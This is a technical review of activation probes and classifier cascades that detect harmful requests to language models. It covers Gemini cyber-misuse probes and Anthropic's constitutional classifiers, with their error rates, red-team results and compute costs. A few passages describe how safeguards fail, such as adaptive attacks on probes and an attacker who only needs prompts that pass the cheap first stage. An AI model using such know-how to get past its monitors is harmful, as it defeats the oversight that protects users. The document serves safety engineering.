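Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because they resemble legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming questions. The probes use only the activations for the input, taken at every token from one layer halfway through the model.

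None of the 3,175 training examples was long. They included 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 attacks spread over a conversation. The test data included prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These were mostly harmless code, and some also had a harmful request at the beginning, near the end or at the very end. Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that could handle such long prompts without training on them, because storing and loading all their hidden states made training 22 times as expensive.

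To choose thresholds and compare classifiers, they combined the error rates into one number. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks have a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions have a weight of 2. The reported totals match this formula:

error = (50·F + 2·S + 5·M) / 57

F and S are the average false positive rates on ordinary traffic and on harmless security questions, and M is the average share of attacks missed. A rise of one percentage point in F counts as much as a rise of ten points in M. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because real attacks are rare and the gate should almost never block an ordinary user.

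The selected probe has F = 0.97%, S = 9.1% and M = 16.5%, which gives an error of about 2.6%, though this is not the share of requests it gets wrong. It misses about one attack in six, averaged over the five kinds of attack in the test.

### How a long prompt hides a short passage

The simplest probe in the study scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 3, and every harmless token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is (150 − 50)/100, or 1, well above the −1 of a harmless prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9998. No practical threshold could separate this from a harmless prompt, even though the probe scored every token of the passage correctly.

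The selected probe averages over short windows instead. A small neural network first transforms each token's hidden state. From the result, the probe calculates a value v_j and a positive weight α_j for each token j. It then takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one:

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, for j from t − 9 to t

score = max over t of v̄_t

In the example, a window inside the harmful passage has an average of 3 however long the rest of the prompt is. (The full probe combines ten of these calculations, each with its own learned weights.)

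The next table compares the averaging probe and the selected probe with two Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to classify the same requests. In the last group of attacks, another language model disguised the requests.

| Measure | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
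| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Missed, long prompts with an attack | 99.1% | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% |
| Missed, attacks over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% |
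| Missed, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% |
| Missed, newly disguised attacks | 47.6% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 3.71% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%. Learned weights alone don't solve the problem, since an attention probe that spread its weights over the entire prompt still missed 88% of these attacks. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to an attention probe's training data, the probe missed only 1.3% and had a weighted error of 2.38%, but this training took far more resources.

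Taking a maximum can cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to score highly by accident. The selected probe's false alarm rate on long ordinary prompts rose only to 1.2%. A different design, which used the highest-scoring token for each of 20 sets of weights, caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best had an error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the selected probe's.

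### A probe, a language model, or both

The selected probe has a lower weighted error than Flash Lite and a higher one than Flash. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their other probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results its error is 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.21%.

The ranking also depends on the metric's weights. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With thresholds chosen for that version, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash. The probe's error was lower because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more attacks, including 39% of those in conversations and 70% of the newly disguised ones. An operator who cares mainly about false alarms could therefore prefer the probe for its accuracy, while one who cares more about missed attacks would prefer Flash.

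The main reason to use the probe is that it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model, according to the study. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which shares an author with the study, also recommends a language model for most classification tasks and a probe where efficiency matters.

The probe and Flash can also be combined, with Flash deciding the cases that fall between the two thresholds described earlier. When 8% of cases were deferred to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone. This is plausible because the two make different mistakes. Flash flagged twice as many harmless short security questions as the probe did, and the probe missed twice as many attacks spread over a conversation as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a combined system can match or beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost, which implies deferring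 only about 2% of cases.

The improvement is less certain than it looks because the error bars overlap and the researchers chose the best operating points by trying thresholds on the test data. An appendix also reports a different share of deferred cases, about 3%, for what appears to be the same setting. The share would probably differ again on live traffic, where attacks are much rarer than in the test data.

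Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in versions of Gemini used by the public. They also caution that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The error rates above come from test sets, not from the Gemini deployment.

### When the harm appears only in the answer

Better probes and more training data can't remove every error, because the prompt doesn't fully determine the answer. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request on 5 of 100 attempts. A pre-generation probe gives all 100 attempts the same score, so the gate has to block them all or serve them all. Serving them is normally the right choice if the request looks harmless and usually leads to a harmless answer, but the gate then lets the five harmful answers through.

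This also limits how well Khatri and colleagues' probe could do on BeaverTails, which labels answers rather than questions. If the dataset contains a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, a probe that reads only the question must misclassify one of them.

The second limit is computational. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some language models, every filter that runs much faster than the model will miss some harmful prompts, because it lacks the time the model has to work out what they ask for. The researchers acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in contrived ways. Their theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't directly apply to probes. But a pre-generation probe can use only what the model has computed by the end of prefill, and a model that reasons at length before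 answering may not work out the harmful meaning of a request until later.

To catch these cases, a system has to keep checking after decoding starts. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) adds a second probe that reads the hidden states of the first few answer tokens and stops the answer if the score is too high. Anthropic's classifiers continue to check the exchange as the model generates the answer.

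## Why pair the probe with a second classifier?

When a probe flags a request, the system can escalate it to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of refusing it. Kramár and colleagues trace this kind of cascade to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Its first stage used little compute and rejected the vast majority of negative cases, so the more compute-intensive stages had few cases to process.

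### Why the first stage can afford false alarms

If a gate refuses every request it flags, each false alarm costs a user an answer. If it escalates them, a false alarm costs only one run of the second classifier. Suppose a probe flags 5% of 1,000,000 harmless requests, and the second classifier wrongly refuses 1% of those 50,000. Only 500 users, or 0.05%, get a wrong refusal. The system's false positive rate is the product of the two stages' rates:

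F = F₁·F₂

F₂ is the second classifier's false positive rate on the harmless requests that the probe flagged. It will usually be higher than the classifier's rate on ordinary traffic, because the probe flags requests that look harmful.

Detection rates multiply too. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 93% of harmful requests. The second classifier cannot correct the probe's misses, because it only receives requests the probe flags. Operators therefore set the probe's threshold low, accepting many false alarms to keep misses rare.

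Probes are good at recognising dangerous subjects, and a low threshold suits that task. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted probes to five models using plainly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, much as Llorente-Saguer had done. Each threshold was set to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs of requests. Each pair covered one topic, but one request sought help with something harmful, such as spreading a malicious program, and the other with legitimate work, such as analysing that program after an attack.

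The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even with new thresholds chosen on similar pairs, the miss rate and false-alarm rate averaged 23% to 33%. The original thresholds rarely flagged XSTest's harmless prompts, so the probes were not simply reacting to alarming words.

If such a probe refused requests on its own, it would shut out most security researchers. It would work as a first stage if the second classifier can tell the two kinds of request apart, which Schwarz did not test. The second classifier also can't verify who the user is, so some of its decisions about whether a security researcher has authorisation will be guesses.

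### The cost of a cascade

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, give the cost per request as

C = c₁ + f·c₂

Here c₁ is the compute used by the first stage, which runs on every request, c₂ is the compute used by the second stage, and f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates. The formula leaves out harmful requests because they make up a negligible share of real traffic.

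Let c₂, the compute the second classifier uses per request, be 1. A first stage that uses a third as much and escalates 10% of requests brings the total to 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. A probe adds almost no compute when the model is already computing the hidden states it reads, so a probe that escalates the same 10% brings the total down to about 0.10. The total is then roughly proportional to f, the share of requests escalated. Even a probe that escalates 40% of harmless requests uses about 60% less compute than running the second classifier on everything.

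McKenzie and colleagues recommend their probe as a first stage. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model they tested detected 55%, so neither would work as a gate on its own. The probe detected far more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which they consider acceptable when a flag only triggers further analysis.

### Which requests to escalate

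McKenzie and colleagues' cascade ranks a batch of conversations by probe score and sends a fixed share of them, those closest to the median, to a language model for a second score. It averages the two scores for these conversations and keeps the probe's score for the rest. The researchers used the median instead of a score of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated.

With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, escalating 40% of conversations worked as well as running that model on all of them. By the formula, this reduces computation by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5, in line with the two- to threefold savings that McKenzie and colleagues report. The combination outperformed both the probe and the second classifier alone, except when the second stage was the strongest model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. In that case, it came close to the larger model's performance with much less computation.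 Adding a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model improved the results even though that model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The probe mistakenly flagged a message about using emergency exit doors to pick up a food delivery, but no longer flagged it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

More training data can also reduce the need for a second stage. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned language models these examples, which might have improved them too.

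The median rule depends on the makeup of the test sets, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two classes. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the median request is harmless, and the rule would use its whole budget on harmless requests and never escalate the highest-scoring ones. For rare harms, an operator should escalate everything above a threshold or, as in the Gemini cascade, everything within a band whose position depends on how serious each kind of error is.

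Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, make a different objection, which resembles the one against escalating whenever a small model is unsure of its answer. The probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the second classifier would do better. They define the value of escalating a request x as

v = P₂(y | x) − P₁(y | x)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the probe and the second classifier assign to the correct label y. In one of their examples, the probe gave a low-stakes medical report a score of 0.05, which was right, and the second classifier gave it almost 1, so v was −0.95. The median rule escalated the report anyway, because its score lay near the middle of the batch. Averaging the two scores gives about 0.53, which a cut-off of 0.5 would turn into a false alarm.

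The correct label is unknown when a request arrives, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the same hidden states and escalate the request when the prediction exceeds a threshold. This also lets the system decide on each request without waiting for a batch. They choose the threshold with the Learn-Then-Test method described earlier, to keep the share of escalated requests within a budget. The system exceeded a 30% budget in only 3% of 500 random splits of the data.

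When the system could escalate up to 35% of requests to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the new rule beat the median rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. The accuracy advantage grew to 6.6 points with a weak second classifier that was usually worse than the probe. If such a classifier's output replaces the probe's, escalating more requests eventually makes the system worse. The new rule stopped escalating at about 35% of requests, even when the budget allowed more.

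The predictions of v were rough. For the strong classifier, their rank correlation with the true values was only 0.33. These datasets were also balanced between high and low stakes. If harms were rare, learning where a second classifier helps would be harder, because there would be few harmful examples to learn from.

### How good a classifier does a probe replace?

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how large a separate classifier has to be to match a probe. Their detectors read only the prompt, so they are pre-generation classifiers. The team trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The guarded model was from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the separate classifiers were smaller models from the same family that needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run.

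Ordinary AUROC gives very little weight to low false positive rates, so the evaluation uses a version that spaces the rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Separate classifier with similar performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | None (worse than the 0.6% one) |
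| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% ones |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% ones |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | The 25% one |

The study's summary describes the linear probes more cautiously, as comparable to a classifier 2% of the model's size. The compute figures for the four detectors are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

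The first two probes differ only in how they combine tokens after training. Averaging over a long prompt drowns out a short harmful passage, as it did in the Gemini tests. The second probe scores each token separately and updates a running value,

e_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·e_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t. The prompt's score is the highest value that e_t reaches, so a few high-scoring tokens in a row are enough wherever they occur. The third probe reads the end of an added question about whether the text contains harmful biological information, much like David and Fomin's instruction.

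Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used these detectors as first stages, with a fully retrained copy of the guarded model as the second. The best cascades used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run that copy on every prompt, without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the moving-average probe was better when the cascade had to use less than 5% of that compute. This is because the retrained layer alone uses 4.25%, which by the formula leaves enough to escalate 0.75% of harmless prompts. The probe leaves enough to escalate 4.9%.

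Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though their first stage was weaker. The researchers attribute this to the two stages making different errors. The first stage clears many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged by mistake, and at a low threshold it clears few harmful ones.

This benefit might disappear under attacks aimed at the cascade itself. The red-team prompts in the test came from people trying to get past other classifiers on other models. An attacker who could test prompts against the cascade would only need to find ones that the first stage passes, since those never reach the second.

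### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's later system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026), uses a probe that keeps running while the model writes its answer, so its results don't show what a pre-generation probe could achieve from the prompt alone.

Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Neither could detect harm that becomes clear only when the prompt and answer are read together, for example when the prompt gives an innocent-sounding term another meaning and the answer then uses it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single exchange classifier, fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, which checks the answer in batches of tokens.

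This raised the cost of classification by 50%, because a larger model had to check the answers. To reduce that cost, the researchers built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third of the size and cost of the second, a newer classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic to the second. Together with other efficiency improvements, the cascade made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. The newer Haiku classifier and its faster software alone accounted for about a threefold saving.

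### Training a probe that reads a growing text

The final system replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe. The probe joins the hidden states from every layer of the guarded model into one input and computes a total z for each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs less than one ten-thousandth as much computation as a 4-billion-parameter classifier.

This probe is harder to train than a prompt-only probe because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges start with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that text towards 0.5.

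The researchers' solution is to weight the tokens unequally. They first average z over the latest 16 tokens to get z̄_t. The loss for an exchange with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless) is then

loss = Σ_t w_t·L(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

L is the standard penalty for a predicted probability that is far from the label. If z̄_t is −3 at two points in the opening and 4 at a later point, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. Training then hardly penalises the low opening scores when the exchange is harmful, and when it is harmless, almost all the loss comes from the false alarm at the later point. This weighting matches how the system is used, since a high score at any point is enough to trigger escalation.

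In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the system stores only one number between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, with each classifier's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the full probe, and more succeeded when it left out the averaging or the weighting, or read fewer layers. The full probe did better than the smaller of the two external classifiers and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier did, which is another reason to send flagged exchanges to a second classifier instead of refusing them.

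### Why two different classifiers help each other

For an escalated exchange, the system computes a weighted sum of the two classifiers' totals, before the sigmoid:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Suppose the system refuses when z_final is above 0 (the paper doesn't give the real threshold), and the probe gives a harmless exchange a total of 3. If the external classifier gives it −4, z_final is 1.65 − 1.80, or −0.15, and the system continues its answer. If the external classifier gives it −1, z_final is 1.65 − 0.45, or 1.20, and the system refuses because the classifier's score isn't negative enough to offset the probe's high score.

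Combining scores helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, the rank correlation was lower between the probe's scores and the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than between the two external classifiers' scores, even though all three had the same kind of training data. Averaging the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only a little. The researchers tuned the weights on the test exchanges, but equal weights worked nearly as well, so the tuning probably didn't inflate the result much.

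A likely reason for the difference is that the external classifiers are separate models that have to interpret the text, while the probe reads the hidden states of the model writing the answer. If a request is worded so obscurely that a small classifier misclassifies it, the guarded model still has to decode the request to answer it, and the probe may pick up the result. Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also says that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. McKenzie and colleagues are less confident and note that targeted attacks on probes do work, though often only for attackers with access to the model's internals.

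### A month of live traffic

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the system needs about 8 times less computation than the earlier cascade and about 40 times less than the single exchange classifier. The cost formula reproduces the first figure. With the cost of the Haiku 4.5 classifier set to 1,

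earlier cascade: 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

cascade with the probe: 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

and 0.433/0.055 is 7.9. The first stage made up 77% of the earlier cascade's cost, so most of the saving comes from making that stage nearly free. This alone would have cut the cost to 0.10, and escalating 5.5% instead of 10% cut it further. Multiplying 7.9 by the earlier cascade's 5.4-fold saving gives 43, which agrees with the second figure.

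The compute saved depends on how much of the traffic the probe escalates. In the researchers' offline tests, a cascade with the probe used a hundredth of the compute needed to run the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange, which implies that the probe escalated about 1% of exchanges. At the live escalation rate of 5.5%, the reduction is only 18-fold.

The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

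| System | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million red-team queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it refuses more traffic than either of the two systems before it. Anthropic announced its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% measured for the original Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The drop from the 0.073% in the first row is about 32%. Anthropic also described the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all traffic refused, including any harmful requests that the system caught.

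The vulnerability rates fall from row to row, but they are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discovered vulnerabilities. If the last system were as easy to break as the first, red-teamers would have had about a 15% chance of finding so few vulnerabilities in it. The test questions, the rewards and the guarded models also changed between campaigns. The rates are good evidence that the savings did not greatly reduce protection, but weaker evidence that protection improved.

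Human red-teamers may also find less than other attackers could. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission on each of eight test questions, against each of three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

Anthropic has since added another check, which runs after each answer and is described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). A short added instruction prompts the model that wrote the answer to assess the conversation. The conversation is already in the key-value cache, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful,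 and 94% of the high-priority ones. The assessment comes too late to stop the answer, but it gives human reviewers a priority score for each conversation, and Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

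## How much time and money does a probe add or save?

A probe needs hidden states, which a model produces during a forward pass (one run of the text through its layers). If the answering model runs that pass anyway, the probe adds only its own arithmetic and the work of collecting the hidden states. If a second model runs just for the probe, the probe also adds that model's prefill (its forward pass over the prompt).

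### The probe's own arithmetic

A linear probe needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each number it reads. A probe that reads a vector of length d from each of L layers therefore needs

operations per token = 2·L·d

A forward pass needs about 2N operations per token, where N is the model's number of parameters. This approximation leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

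Cunningham and colleagues compare a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B with a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B. They use 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers for the 27B model, but its configuration file on the model-hosting site Hugging Face lists 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. The table repeats their calculation with the configuration file's dimensions and the 4B model's parameter count from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

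| | Published calculation | With the actual dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, operations per token | 377,000 | 667,000 |
| Separate classifier, operations per token | 8 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Ratio | 21,000 to 1 | 12,000 to 1 |

The 7.8 billion includes 1.4 billion operations to turn the last hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A classifier that outputs a single score can skip that step, which brings the ratio down to about 10,000 to 1. The published example overstates the ratio by about a factor of two, but the probe's arithmetic is negligible either way.

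Copying the hidden states off the GPU can take longer than the probe's arithmetic. At two bytes per number, the hidden states from all 62 layers for a 1,000-token prompt take up 667 megabytes, and copying them at an assumed 25 gigabytes per second would take 27 milliseconds. The system can avoid this by multiplying each layer's hidden states by the probe's weights on the GPU and keeping only a running total for each token. A probe that reads one layer at the last token needs only 11 kilobytes for the whole prompt.

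### How long the user waits

Llorente-Saguer timed three guard models and a harm probe, running the probe both with its own forward pass and sharing the answering model's. Milios and Pal timed their scout, and Varshney and colleagues report a delay for their router's encoder.

| What runs | Delay | Hardware | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probe, sharing a forward pass | 4 ms | RTX 3070 Mobile | Measured |
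| Harm probe with its own forward pass | 26 ms | RTX 3070 Mobile | Measured |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 50 ms | RTX 3090 | Measured |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 74 ms | RTX 3090 | Measured |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 90 ms | RTX 3090 | Measured |
| Scout (4 billion) | 19–28 ms | One H100 | Measured, one request at a time |
| Router's encoder (35 billion) | 510 ms | Not stated | Apparently calculated from published speeds |

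The probe ran on a laptop graphics card and the guard models on a faster desktop card, which puts the probe at a disadvantage. But the probe's models had only 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, so the 26 ms does not show that a probe with its own forward pass is faster than a guard model of the same size. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe would need about the same forward pass as Llama Guard 3. The probe's large speed advantage comes from sharing the forward pass that the model already runs to generate its answer.

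Even 4 ms is far longer than the arithmetic takes. Llorente-Saguer's scoring code uses NumPy, a library that runs on the CPU, so most of the delay probably comes from collecting and copying the hidden states. A better implementation could reduce that delay.

The scout's delay also includes a large part that doesn't depend on prompt length. Average prompt length varied almost tenfold across Milios and Pal's datasets, from 127 to 1,216 tokens, but the longest median delay was less than 1.5 times the shortest.

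Varshney and colleagues report that their encoder adds 0.76% to the cost of a query and 0.79% to the time it takes. Both percentages are low because the average answer takes 64 seconds and costs 2.7 cents, while the encoder takes half a second and costs 0.02 cents. The user still waits an extra half second for the first word, which would be noticeable in a chat where answers normally start at once. The encoder would also add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Milios and Pal paid 0.09 cents per LiveCodeBench problem with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same encoder pass would add 23% to that.

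The choice of model affects the total time much more than the encoder does. Varshney and colleagues calculate that answers take an average of 64 seconds with their router, 54 seconds with the text router and 62 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. They based these times on published model speeds and the recorded answer lengths, and did not run the complete system to measure them.

### One request, four outcomes

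Suppose a request has 1,000 prompt tokens and would get a 500-token answer. An 8-billion-parameter model processes the prompt first, and a probe reads its hidden states. The operator can escalate to a 32-billion-parameter model. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues, who used Qwen3 models of these two sizes, calculate the time for an answer of L tokens as

T = TTFT + (L − 1)·TPOT

TTFT is the time to the first token, including prefill, and TPOT is the time for each later token. In this example, we assume a TTFT of 50 ms and a TPOT of 10 ms for the small model, a TTFT of 150 ms and a TPOT of 25 ms for the large one, and an extra 4 ms for the probe. The operation counts use the approximation that a model with N parameters needs 2N operations per token.

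| Outcome | Operations (trillions) | First words | Complete response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model answers | 16 + 8 = 24 | 54 ms | 5.0 s |
| The system declines | 16 | 54 ms | 54 ms |
| The gate blocks the request | 16 | 54 ms | 54 ms |
| The large model answers after escalation | 16 + 64 + 32 = 112 | 204 ms | 12.7 s |
| The large model answers directly, with no probe | 64 + 32 = 96 | 150 ms | 12.6 s |

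Declining or blocking a request saves the decoding but not the prefill. This cuts operations by a third and time by 99%. The two figures differ because the GPU has to read all the model's weights again for each new token of the answer. A busy server shares that reading among many requests, so the saving in money usually lies between the two figures. The saving is larger for a model that reasons at length. With a 10,000-token answer, decoding would account for 91% of the operations.

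Blocking saves much less if the model would have refused anyway. A 50-token refusal takes only 0.8 trillion operations and half a second.

Escalating a request repeats the prefill on the large model and wastes the small model's 16 trillion operations. Compared with sending the request straight to the large model, this costs 17% more and makes the user wait 54 ms longer for the first word.

An external encoder wastes a different amount. A 4-billion-parameter scout needs 8 trillion operations for this prompt and delays every first token by about 25 ms, whichever model answers. Reading the small model's own hidden states wastes 16 trillion operations, but only on escalated requests. If both probes are equally accurate, the small model's own probe uses less computation when

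share escalated < encoder's prefill / small model's prefill

In this example, that means escalating fewer than half of the requests. An operator could hide the scout's delay by starting the small model's prefill at the same time, but every escalated request would then waste both passes.

When Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues compare their router's waiting times with those of a DeBERTa router, they include their own router's wasted prefill but not DeBERTa's running time, which slightly favours DeBERTa. They measured the two Qwen3 models' speeds on two H100s and put them into the formula above, using the same average answer length for both models. The result is therefore an estimate for a server without queues.

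### Why refusals save so little

A safety gate refuses too few requests to save many output tokens. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. If all answers were the same length, those refusals would save at most 0.05% of output tokens. The real saving would be smaller because the system sometimes stops an answer partway through.

Replacing a separate classifier saves far more computation than the refusals do. Cunningham and colleagues report that the original Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, and that their final system needs 3.5% as much computation as their own version of that earlier design. If their version also added 23%, the final system adds about 0.8%, and the operator saves computation equal to about 22% of the model's own, more than 400 times what the refusals save. The 0.8% is an estimate because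 the original classifiers and their version may not have had the same overhead.

An operator that had no classifier before saves nothing by adding a probe. It pays a little for the probe and more for any second classifier that checks the requests the probe flags.

Abstention can save more, because a system may decline a substantial share of questions. If it declines 20% of them and their answers would have been average in length, it avoids a fifth of the decoding. The saving could be larger for programming problems, where declining those with low scores would remove some of the longest answers. Milios and Pal found that, on LiveCodeBench problems that every other candidate always solved, a model tended to write more when its predicted chance of success was lower, with rank correlations of −0.65 to −0.85.

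### When a router pays for itself

Suppose that, without a router, an operator would pay C per query for a given accuracy. A router that reaches the same accuracy saves a share s of that cost, before paying e for the encoder. It is worth using when

s·C > e, or C > e/s

The next table assumes a saving of 20%.

| Encoder | Cost per 1,000 queries | Break-even cost without a router, per 1,000 queries |
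|---|---|---|
| Varshney and colleagues' encoder, at API prices | $0.207 | $1.04 |
| Milios and Pal's scout on LiveCodeBench, self-hosted | $0.015 | $0.075 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $56 per 1,000 queries in Varshney and colleagues' frontier pool, so their encoder would pay for itself with a saving of 0.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $0.11 to $1.66 per 1,000 queries across Milios and Pal's nine datasets. On five of them, it cost less than the $1.04 needed to break even.

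Milios and Pal calculated how much of their router's saving is spent on running the scout. With the scout self-hosted on an H100 at an assumed $2 per hour, its cost was 2% to 10% of the saving on four datasets and about 30% on two with long prompts, APPS and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They also priced it at $0.12 per million tokens, the rate for the smallest Qwen3 model that the API service OpenRouter listed. At that rate, its cost was 6% to 51% of the saving on most datasets and exceeded the saving on APPS. Including the scout's cost, the router with a 4-billion-parameter scout cost 7% less than one with a 14-billion-parameter scout on LiveCodeBench and 11% less on MMLU-Pro.

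For a router that reads the small model's own hidden states, let P be the cost of the small model's prefill, D the cost of its decoding, and B the full cost of an answer from the large model. If the router escalates a share r of queries, it costs less than always using the large model when

P + (1 − r)·D + r·B < B, or (1 − r)·(B − D) > P

With the operation counts from the four-outcome example, this becomes (1 − r)·88 > 16, so the small model has to answer at least 18% of the queries. If we compare average waiting times instead, it has to answer only 0.7%.

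These conditions assume that routing does not reduce accuracy. If it does, the operator also has to subtract the value of the lost correct answers from the savings. If a correct answer is worth 1 cent, losing 0.15 percentage points of accuracy costs as much as the self-hosted scout's pass on LiveCodeBench.

Training data is a one-time cost. Running all five of Milios and Pal's candidate models once on 1,000 LiveCodeBench problems would cost about $6. Their router saves about $0.46 per 1,000 queries compared with using DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone, at the setting where it keeps 90% of that model's accuracy. The savings would cover the cost of the labels after about 13,000 queries, ignoring the lost accuracy and the cost of grading. Repeated samples or human graders would raise that number considerably.

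### What the serving software has to provide

The operator must be able to change the software that runs the answering model to put a probe on it. Llorente-Saguer used forward hooks, functions that run whenever a layer finishes and can copy its output. A live system must also hold back the answer until the score is ready, and then continue from the cache, free the cache, or send the prompt to another model. For the method of Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues, the software must also apply separate weights to the extra token and keep that token out of the cache.

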